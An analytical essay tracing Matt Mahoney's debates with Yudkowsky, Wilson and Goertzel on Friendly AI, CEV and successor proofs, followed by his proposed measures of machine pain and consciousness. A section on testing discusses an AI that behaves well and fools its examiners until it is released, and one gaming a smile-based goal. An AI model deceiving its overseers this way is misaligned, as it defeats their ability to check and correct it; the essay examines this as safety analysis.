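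CEV deliberately refers to human wishes instead of listing them, which is what Mahoney called cheating. Yudkowsky also expected an AI to need little teaching. According to *What I Think, If Not Why*, a well-designed mind could manage with a small pool of programmer-teachers and, later, a huge pool of electronic data. Large language models have since given Luke's side some support. Nobody wrote out human wishes for them bit by bit, yet after training on ordinary text they can usually predict which of two outcomes people would prefer. They still have no access to what a person has never told anyone, and a machine that can predict our wishes won't necessarily act on them.

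A pointer can also point at the wrong thing. Bill Hibbard had proposed building machines that recognise expressions of human happiness and treat them as their values. This proposal needs very few bits, but a powerful machine could satisfy it by manufacturing smiling faces. In 2006 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled him out because Hibbard's was published.

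Telling a machine to do what people want also has a problem, because the machine can change what they want. In comments on LessWrong, Mahoney, posting as MattMahoney, noted that a person's desire for heroin depends on how often they have tried it. The machine could start by giving people a desire that is easy to satisfy. CEV is meant to prevent this by using what people would want if they knew more, but someone would have to decide whether trying heroin counts as knowing more.

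Mahoney also wrote that if Friendly AI were easy, the world would not still be paying people $70 trillion a year for work that machines aren't smart enough to do. He tied friendliness to capability because he defined Friendliness as doing what people want, which requires much the same knowledge of people as doing their jobs. Mahoney's argument does not cover the machine that worried Yudkowsky most, one that has this knowledge and uses it for something else.

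### Who counts as human?

Mahoney didn't answer the point about interfaces. That evening he sent Luke a link to CEV, which he called "much more detailed" than his own definition but flawed in the same way, because it did not define "human". He gave the examples of embryos, animals and terminally ill people in a coma, and expected the problem to get worse with simulated people and hybrids of humans and software. He thought these questions had no correct answers, only opinions based on cultural beliefs, but that a complete definition of Friendliness had to settle them.

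Other critics had also looked for undefined words in Yudkowsky's proposals. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) credited an earlier version of CEV with no longer relying on terms such as "good" and "mistaken" that the Singularity Institute had failed to define. Mahoney had found an undefined term that remained, and an interface can't remove it, because a pointer to human wishes has to specify whose wishes it means.

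A defender of CEV could start with the people whose status nobody disputes and let their better-informed wishes settle the other cases, but the result could depend on who chose those people. The plan might work for animals, if people who understood animals better would come to agree about them. But Mahoney's first message had also included slaves and women among the doubtful cases, and a slave owner drawing up the list in 1800 could have left out the slaves and believed that nobody who mattered disagreed. The method would then work only if the slave owners would have changed their minds after learning more. Simulated people are another problem because, if every copy counts, someone could win any disagreement by making a million copies of themselves.

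Mahoney's demand for a *complete* definition was a strict one. Courts and hospitals decide cases involving comas and embryos every day without one, and an AI could leave the hard cases to them. It would still need to know whose courts to respect, but that is a much smaller question than the one he posed.

### Testing a machine that may lie

Mahoney also objected that nobody can test for friendliness without first being sure that the tester is friendly. "How do you know it isn't lying?" he asked. Luke had asked for automated tests, so the tester would be a program. To judge whether a powerful AI was good for humanity, that program would need to understand Friendliness well, and somebody would have to test that understanding too.

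Even if the examiner is human and honest, a machine whose goals require its release has a reason to behave well until then, whatever it plans to do afterwards. Luke's last step, revising prototypes until one passes, makes it more likely that an unfriendly machine will get through. Suppose, for illustration, that one prototype in a hundred is Friendly and always passes, while each of the others has a 10% chance of fooling the test. Out of 1,000 prototypes, 10 Friendly ones and 99 unfriendly ones would pass, so the odds are about ten to one that the first to pass is unfriendly. Developers could improve the odds by using tests that the machine can't recognise, or by examining its internal workings. Mahoney was too absolute in ruling out testing, but he was right that a pass proves little when the machine has a reason to fake it.

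Luke himself proposed a test that shows the problem. The AI would get a laboratory full of stock ingredients and the instruction to "create something that will make me trip", with the grade given an hour after delivery. He meant this as a test of intelligence that an examiner of no great intelligence could give. But the examiner would have to swallow whatever the AI made, which nobody should do without already knowing that the AI is friendly.

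On LessWrong, Mahoney went further and wrote that if we were smart enough to understand an AI's policy, it would not be smart enough to be dangerous. He still held a version of this view in 2025, when he wrote that nobody could control an AI more intelligent than people because "control requires prediction and prediction measures intelligence". But control requires predicting only the results you care about. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be fairly sure of losing. If developers could be as sure that an AI would never harm anyone, they wouldn't need to predict how it would do its work.

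### Getting it right every time

Goertzel's institute also sponsored a list called Singularity, where Mahoney argued about safety with Michael Wilson, director of research and development at Bitphase AI. Wilson wanted a formal proof of Friendliness. If that turned out to be impossibly difficult, he would consider a hybrid in which developers would prove some limits on the AI's behaviour and then calculate that it would probably stay Friendly within them.

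Mahoney thought the hybrid was still risky. He imagined an AGI modelled on the brain, with human weaknesses such as unreliable arithmetic and a small short-term memory. People can solve more problems with a pencil and paper, more again with a computer, and still more with control of a network of millions of computers. An AGI with the same tools could program the network to build a more powerful AGI, which could build another. The original designers and every machine in the chain would have to get Friendliness right.

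Wilson agreed entirely and added that the AGI would probably think faster than a person and wouldn't need a keyboard. He also agreed that small uncertainties would build up as the system rewrote itself, until they made a theory based on probabilities useless.

Suppose, for example, that each AGI has a 1% chance of building an unfriendly successor, and nobody ever repairs the damage. The chance that the line of successors is still Friendly after 100 generations is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 500 generations it is under 1%. For the line to have a 99% chance of staying Friendly for 100 generations, the failure rate per generation could be no more than about 0.01%.

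This was why Wilson preferred a proof, backed up by many layers of redundancy. If developers can prove that a Friendly AI builds only Friendly successors, the same proof covers every generation. The proof may contain a mistake, but that risk doesn't grow with the number of generations. If there is a 5% chance that the proof is wrong, the chance of success is 95% after either 100 generations or 500.

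Mahoney took the same premise as a warning that the project might fail. Together with his argument to Luke, it leaves little hope for Wilson's remedy, since nobody can prove that a machine meets a definition too long to write down. But developers wouldn't have to spell out an AI's goal to prove that the AI preserves it, just as they can prove that a program copies files correctly without knowing what the files contain. If the goal is a pointer to human wishes, the proof has to show that each successor keeps the pointer. It wouldn't show that the developers chose the right pointer, and the AI would preserve a wrong one too.

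Yudkowsky was working on the first of these problems. He said on his website that his longer-term aim was a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself "deterministically and precisely", including the part that does the modifying. Wilson had pointed to safeguards in Yudkowsky's early work as a fallback if no proof was available, but Yudkowsky came to consider everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

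It isn't clear that Mahoney and Yudkowsky ever argued about Friendliness directly, although both posted on SL4. Both treated it as a very hard problem, but they drew different conclusions about what to do. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky criticised his younger self for not saying "Stop" even after noticing the problem. Mahoney expected somebody to build AI anyway, for the $1 quadrillion payoff. If he was right about the incentive, one careful researcher stopping wouldn't prevent others from going ahead, though that wouldn't make the resulting AI any safer.

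### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, published in October 2010, rejected the premise that AGI would probably be disastrous without a proof of Friendliness. He complained that nobody at the institute had set out a clear argument for the idea, so he had to construct one himself. In his version, an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture will probably have a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in ability. The takeoff will then probably produce a superhuman AGI whose design, like the vast majority of possible minds, doesn't fit human values well enough to keep people happy, or keep them around at all. Goertzel said the argument made sense if you accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

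The premise about possible minds is the weakest. Even if most of them would be bad for humanity, developers don't pick a mind at random. They build a system for human purposes and train it on what people say and do, which should make it more likely than a random mind to share some human values. We can't work out how much more likely by counting possible minds. Goertzel's doubt doesn't make the risk small, either. If each of the two steps marked "probably" has a 70% chance, the disaster still has a 49% chance.

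Yudkowsky understood Goertzel to believe that programmers should raise a young AI, reward it for good behaviour and learn about AI morality as they went along. This avoids Mahoney's 10^17 bits, since a teacher can give examples without a complete definition. It doesn't address Mahoney's worry about lying, because a pupil can learn what the teacher likes to hear. Goertzel nevertheless agreed with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, that humans were "on a risky course in general" (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*).

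### What Mahoney expected to happen to humanity

Mahoney worried less about a single machine with the wrong goal than about what the internet could become. When it had two billion users, he suggested on LessWrong, posting as MattMahoney, that it might already be the "seed" AI that others were waiting for. He asked where its reward button was, and where anyone had coded its goal of making humans happy. He thought it could grow into something that would "marginalize human brains as an insignificant component". If AI develops this way, there is no single program that anyone could make Friendly or build CEV into.

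In another comment there, MattMahoney predicted with 95% confidence that all life would become extinct before any singularity could happen. He reasoned that evolution is a chaotic process whose only permanent stable state is a dead planet. Even if that is true, it doesn't show when life would end, and if that took five billion years, a singularity could happen first.

In his 2025 essay, Mahoney wrote that he and others had "focused on the wrong risks" when they worried about an unfriendly singularity, and that AI "will kill us by giving us everything we want". He expects most people to live alone with robotic pets and lovers, watch entertainment generated just for them, and lose the skills they need to talk to each other. He forecasts that the world's population will peak at 9 billion by mid-century, then fall rapidly as people stop having children. At the end of the essay, he says that he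 can't tell whether AI will bring about the end of humanity, and that a small group might reject modern technology and go on reproducing.

These machines do what people want, which meets most of Mahoney's 2009 definition of Friendliness. He now describes them as genies that grant every wish "except happiness". Yudkowsky had designed CEV to address this gap between what people ask for and what they would want if they understood the consequences.

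## Can a program feel pleasure or pain, and what did Mahoney mean by consciousness?

In December 2007 Mahoney gave the AGI list a way to calculate how much pain a program can feel. His example was autobliss, a small program that learns from reward and punishment. He calculated that it could feel one ten-millionth as much pain as a person.

Such a program can be very simple. Suppose it receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to learn whether to answer 0 or 1 in each of the four possible cases. For each case it stores a number showing how strongly it leans towards answering 1. A reward moves the number towards the answer the program just gave, and a punishment moves it away. Four 32-bit numbers use 128 bits, close to the 10^2 bits that Mahoney allowed for everything autobliss could learn.

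Few people would say that a program feels pain when one of those numbers falls. Mahoney denied that feeling pleasure and pain depends on consciousness, which he called "just a circular definition". He linked to an article on philosophical zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. A zombie that burns its hand says "ouch" and pulls away, but feels no pain. If consciousness is defined as what a zombie lacks, the claim that pain requires consciousness means only that felt pain requires feeling.

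A poster called Richard, probably the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, answered that this was not circular. He wrote that consciousness and pain are both subjective, so one explanation could resolve both. Loosemore's paper *Consciousness in Human and Machine* proposes such an explanation. When a sufficiently powerful mind tries to analyse its own consciousness, its analysis mechanism reaches a point where it can go no further, and the mind concludes that consciousness is real but indescribable. Autobliss, a learner with 10^2 bits of memory, has no such mechanism, so the theory gives no reason to think it is conscious.

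### How strong is a reward?

Mahoney started from AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable model of an ideal agent. In this model, the agent and its environment are two computers that exchange symbols. At each step the environment also sends the agent a numerical reward, and the agent tries to maximize the total.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned experts' informal definitions of intelligence into a measure that applies to any machine. As Mahoney summarised it, a machine's intelligence is the total reward it can expect in a random environment, whose program someone writes by flipping coins. A given 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 tries and a given 20-bit program about once in a million, so simple environments count for more. The best strategy, in his summary, is to guess at each step that the environment runs on the shortest program that fits everything seen so far. (AIXI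 actually considers every program that fits, and gives the short ones more weight.)

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards and penalties by a thousand doesn't change its behaviour. If it prefers a total reward of 5 to one of 3, it will also prefer 5,000 to 3,000. So the size of a reward or penalty doesn't measure how much pleasure or pain the agent feels. Mahoney wrote that in people and animals, by contrast, doubling a payment or an electric shock roughly doubles the change in behaviour.

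He therefore looked at what a reward does to the agent. If a reinforcement R changes the agent from state S1 to state S2, then

|R| ≤ K(S2|S1),

where K(S2|S1) is the complexity of the new state given the old one. A punishment that leaves the agent exactly as it was has no strength at all.

Mahoney thought this matched common experience. Patients under anaesthesia feel no pain during surgery and remember nothing of it. Hallucinogens and other drugs that speed up learning also heighten pain and pleasure, and children learn faster than adults and react more strongly. He reasoned that if a person can learn 10^9 bits and autobliss can learn 10^2, autobliss can feel 10^-7 times as much as a person. Similarly, a person can feel 1,000 times as much as a mouse, because a human brain is 1,000 times larger.

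But the formula only sets a maximum. It allows autobliss anything from 0 to 100 units of pain, and most people would have guessed 0. To conclude that autobliss feels 10^-7 as much as a person, you also have to assume that both feel the same fraction of their maximum.

Mahoney was also comparing lifetimes, and the result reverses over a single second. By Landauer's estimate, the source of the 10^9 bits, a person stores about half a bit a second, while a computer could train autobliss to its full 100 bits in well under a second. The limit on autobliss's pain in that second would be 200 times the limit on a person's.

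Learning and feeling may also not be so closely linked. Someone given twenty identical electric shocks learns almost nothing new from the last one, but it may hurt as much as the first. Mahoney could answer that each shock still changes the brain briefly. In that case the measure has to include much more than long-term memory, and 10^9 bits is the wrong figure. The LessWrong essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* quotes neuroscientists who distinguish three reward signals in the brain, for liking, wanting and learning. They found that a single neuron can carry all three, at different moments or in different ways. If liking and learning are separate signals, the amount learned needn't match the amount felt.

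### Is a number an emotion?

Mike Tintner, another subscriber, asked whether Mahoney's machines would have a self to feel emotions and, if so, why. Mahoney answered no. He was proposing a measure of reinforcement for any intelligence, whether human, animal or machine.

Tintner didn't think this answered his point. He compared Mahoney's learner to a formula for buying more of a share when its price rises and selling when it falls. He argued that emotions involve a body and its hormones, conflict with each other, and are felt by a self. If a positive or negative value were enough, every plus or minus sign in a calculation would give pleasure or pain.

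Mahoney's definition answers the objection about plus signs, because a sum that leaves the machine unchanged has a strength of zero. But under the same definition, a trading program that learns from its losses would have some capacity for pain. Tintner didn't explain why hormones should produce feelings when numbers can't, and a programmer could give a machine simulated hormones and conflicting rewards. Still, he had found the main weakness in Mahoney's argument, which was that Mahoney had worked out how much autobliss could feel without giving a reason to think that it felt anything.

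Mahoney made no claims about whether it was wrong to inflict pain on animals or programs, and wrote of his figures, "You can interpret this how you wish." He considered morality an evolved cultural belief. People believe in compassion for other humans, he argued, because tribes that practised it towards their own members were more successful than tribes that didn't. He added that "likewise, we eat animals." This argument may explain where the belief came from without settling whether people should stop punishing a program.

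Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, did draw a moral conclusion. He argued that sentience comes in degrees, and that existing programs trained by reward deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral concern because they have simplified versions of some of the processes behind animal wellbeing. He warned against relying on a single measure of sentience, because a programmer can always build a trivial machine that scores well on it. He preferred to apply many tests at once and to ask whether the machine's algorithms resemble a brain's.

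### From a limit to a measure

In *A formal measure of subjective experience*, posted to SL4 on 9 March 2008, Mahoney dropped the inequality and defined K(S2|S1) as the amount of experience for any event that changes an agent from S1 to S2.

Mahoney assumed that people have experience and that it occurs in the brain. He used the philosopher David Chalmers's thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and presumably the experience doesn't disappear either. Mahoney concluded that any computer that carries out the same function as the brain must have experience too. If rocks and dead people have none, then experience is a property that some computing machines have and others lack, and K(S2|S1) is "one possible measure" of it. He wrote that a rationalist would reject zombies because no test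 could tell one from a human.

The last step is the weak one, as McCabe (2008) pointed out the same day. A property divides machines into those that have it and those that don't, and even ten machines can be divided in 2^10, or 1,024, ways. Showing that experience is one of these properties doesn't show which one. McCabe also objected that a five-line Python program can have positive complexity, though everyone agrees that it understands nothing. This objection is slightly off, because Mahoney was measuring the change in a machine's state, not the complexity of its program. But a five-line program can also score high on Mahoney's measure, which is the kind of trivial case Tomasik warned about. If the program fills a one-terabyte disk with random bits, it changes the machine's state by 8 × 10^12 bits. That is 8,000 times the experience in a human lifetime, if a lifetime holds 10^9 bits.

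Mahoney accepted the odd conclusion that if people have experience, compression programs do too. He argued that the compression program zip learns in all three of the ways that people do: it can recall past events, because decompression restores them exactly; it gives a symbol a higher probability after seeing it; and it has a goal, to make the output short. McCabe replied that compressors have no explicit goals, as far as he knew, and that at least one common method doesn't represent probabilities explicitly.

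Mahoney then worked out what would follow if harm were wrong only when done to things that have experience, without taking a position on whether that is true. Torturing people and then erasing all memory of it would be ethical, because they end in the state they started in and K(S2|S1) = 0. Creating a person and then killing them would be ethical whatever happened in between, because the person doesn't exist at the start or the end.

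These conclusions depend on comparing only the first state with the last. If you compare the victim before the torture with the victim during it, K is well above zero. Adding up the experience moment by moment would count the torture, and erasing the memory afterwards wouldn't reduce the total.

### The lookup table and the two operators

That same month, SL4 subscribers were arguing about whether a functionalist has to accept that a giant lookup table (GLUT) is conscious. Functionalists believe that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. A GLUT is an imagined table that stores a response to every possible input, so it can imitate a mind just by looking up responses.

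Corbin (2008) thought it was not. He explained why with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn each pattern of cells on a grid into the next. A computer could update a board a trillion cells wide and a trillion high by applying the rules to every cell, or it could use the whole board, 10^24 bits, as an address and look up the next board in a table. An outsider would see the same sequence of boards either way, but Corbin did not regard the lookup as genuine computation. If the boards were the states of a brain, he argued, looking them up would not produce consciousness.

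Stathis Papaioannou asked about a computation divided between two machines. An operator in Australia stops a conscious machine in state S(n) and sends that state to an operator in Vienna, who works out the next state, S(n+1), and starts a second machine from it. In a variation, the Australian sends a list of all possible states without saying which is right, which Papaioannou thought was the same as sending nothing. He asked whether consciousness would be interrupted if the operator in Vienna picked S(n+1) by luck.

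Mahoney admitted that he hadn't followed the whole thread. But anyone who insists that consciousness exists, he wrote on 18 March in *A model of consciousness*, needs "a plausible mathematical model of it" before drawing any conclusions. He proposed treating mental states as strings of bits, or equivalently as natural numbers. A mind passes from S(i) to S(i+1) by gaining a little information and losing less:

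K(S(i+1)|S(i)) > K(S(i)|S(i+1)).

In his example, each state is the previous state with a random bit added to the end. Going from 0110 to 01101 takes one bit of information, because you need to know which digit to add. Going back takes none, because you delete the last digit whatever it is. Mahoney defined the direction in which time seems to pass as the direction that takes more information. He defined the experience between moments i and j as K(S(j)|S(i)), the amount of information needed to produce the state at j from the state at i.

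Mahoney replied to Papaioannou that consciousness isn't interrupted, because a short program turns S(n) into S(n+1), just as at any other step, and it makes no difference where the machines are. He added that the operator could find the latest state by ordering S(1) to S(n) by conditional complexity.

That would work for a list of the states the machine had been through, but Papaioannou's list contained every possible state. If the states are four bits long, there are 16 of them, and nothing about 0110 shows that the Australian machine stopped there.

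The rule for the direction of time has a more serious problem. The operator in Vienna can work out S(n+1) from S(n), so going forwards takes almost no information, but going back may take more. Suppose a machine adds 3 and 4, stores the 7 and forgets the original numbers. Getting from 3 and 4 to 7 takes no extra information, but to get back you have to know which pair was added. By Mahoney's rule, time therefore runs backwards, from the 7 to the 3 and 4. The rule suits a mind that keeps taking in new information and remembers most of it, but it gives the wrong answer for a closed machine that forgets.

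### Birth without death

Mahoney then used the model to argue that a mind has a beginning but no end, so nobody experiences their own death. In the model, every state has an endless series of possible successors because you can always add another bit to a string. The series has a beginning because removing bits eventually leaves none.

This follows only if every possible successor is an actual experience. When a person dies, the string that describes their last mental state still has successors, in the sense that longer strings exist, but their brain never enters the states those strings describe. Mahoney needed the strings alone to be enough for experience. He ended by writing that you have conscious experience "because N exists", where N is the set of natural numbers, but he gave no argument for this.

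The multiverse depends on the same assumption. Each state has many possible successors only a few bits away. In the random-bit example, there are two after one step and 1,024 after ten. If all of them are experienced, then for every universe in which you die there is another in which you survive. But the model treats each successor as just a string and doesn't assign it a probability, so you can't use it to predict whether you will finish your breakfast or see the room turn into a fish.

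Corbin had abandoned strict functionalism years earlier to avoid conclusions like these. He didn't want to have to believe in "platonia", a timeless realm in which all such patterns already exist, or dismiss ordinary moral concern about other people's suffering. Mahoney's model shows why someone might worry about that, because if every possible state is experienced simply because numbers exist, then so is every possible torture, and nobody can prevent it.

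### Where did the table come from?

Mahoney's model uses only the states and the information that separates them, K. A lookup table that steps through the same states as a brain has the same values of K, so under the model it has the same experience, even though it looks up each state instead of calculating it.

How the machine encodes its states matters. Armstrong (2008) considered what happens when a hash function, a rule that scrambles data, replaces every state with another. His example was a rule that turns any polynomial into one of the next lower degree, as differentiation turns x^3 into 3x^2. The rule is easy to state for polynomials but very hard to state for their scrambled versions, because you first have to describe the scrambling. He concluded that an explanation of consciousness and an equivalent scrambled lookup table are not equivalent for us. In Mahoney's model, the same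 scrambling could turn a small step between two states into an enormous one, so a mind could stop qualifying as conscious just because its states were encoded differently.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky considered how the table came to exist. GAZP stands for "Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle", his view that if you trace talk about consciousness back to its source, you generally find something conscious. He calculated that a table covering every conversation of twenty remarks, each ten words long, in an 850-word vocabulary would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries. Such a table was extremely unlikely to give human answers by accident, so he asked where the answers came from.

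If someone computed the table from a description of a human brain, a conscious process produced the answers. The table is then like a mobile phone, which can transmit talk about consciousness because a person is speaking on the other end of the line. If someone generated vast numbers of random tables and picked one that sounded human, whatever did the picking was probably conscious. And if a philosopher stipulates that the right table turned up by chance, the philosopher is the source of the answers. Yudkowsky thought that a table which really arose by pure chance would not be conscious, because there had "got to be more to it than inputs and outputs". A commenter replied that he had no problem with a conscious GLUT (giant lookup table).

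Under Mahoney's model, the table made by chance would have experience if it passed through the right states, because its origin doesn't matter. Yudkowsky said the table would have no experience. He also considered a chatbot that remixes what people have written about consciousness. He concluded that the people who wrote the original text were conscious, but that leaves open whether the chatbot is.
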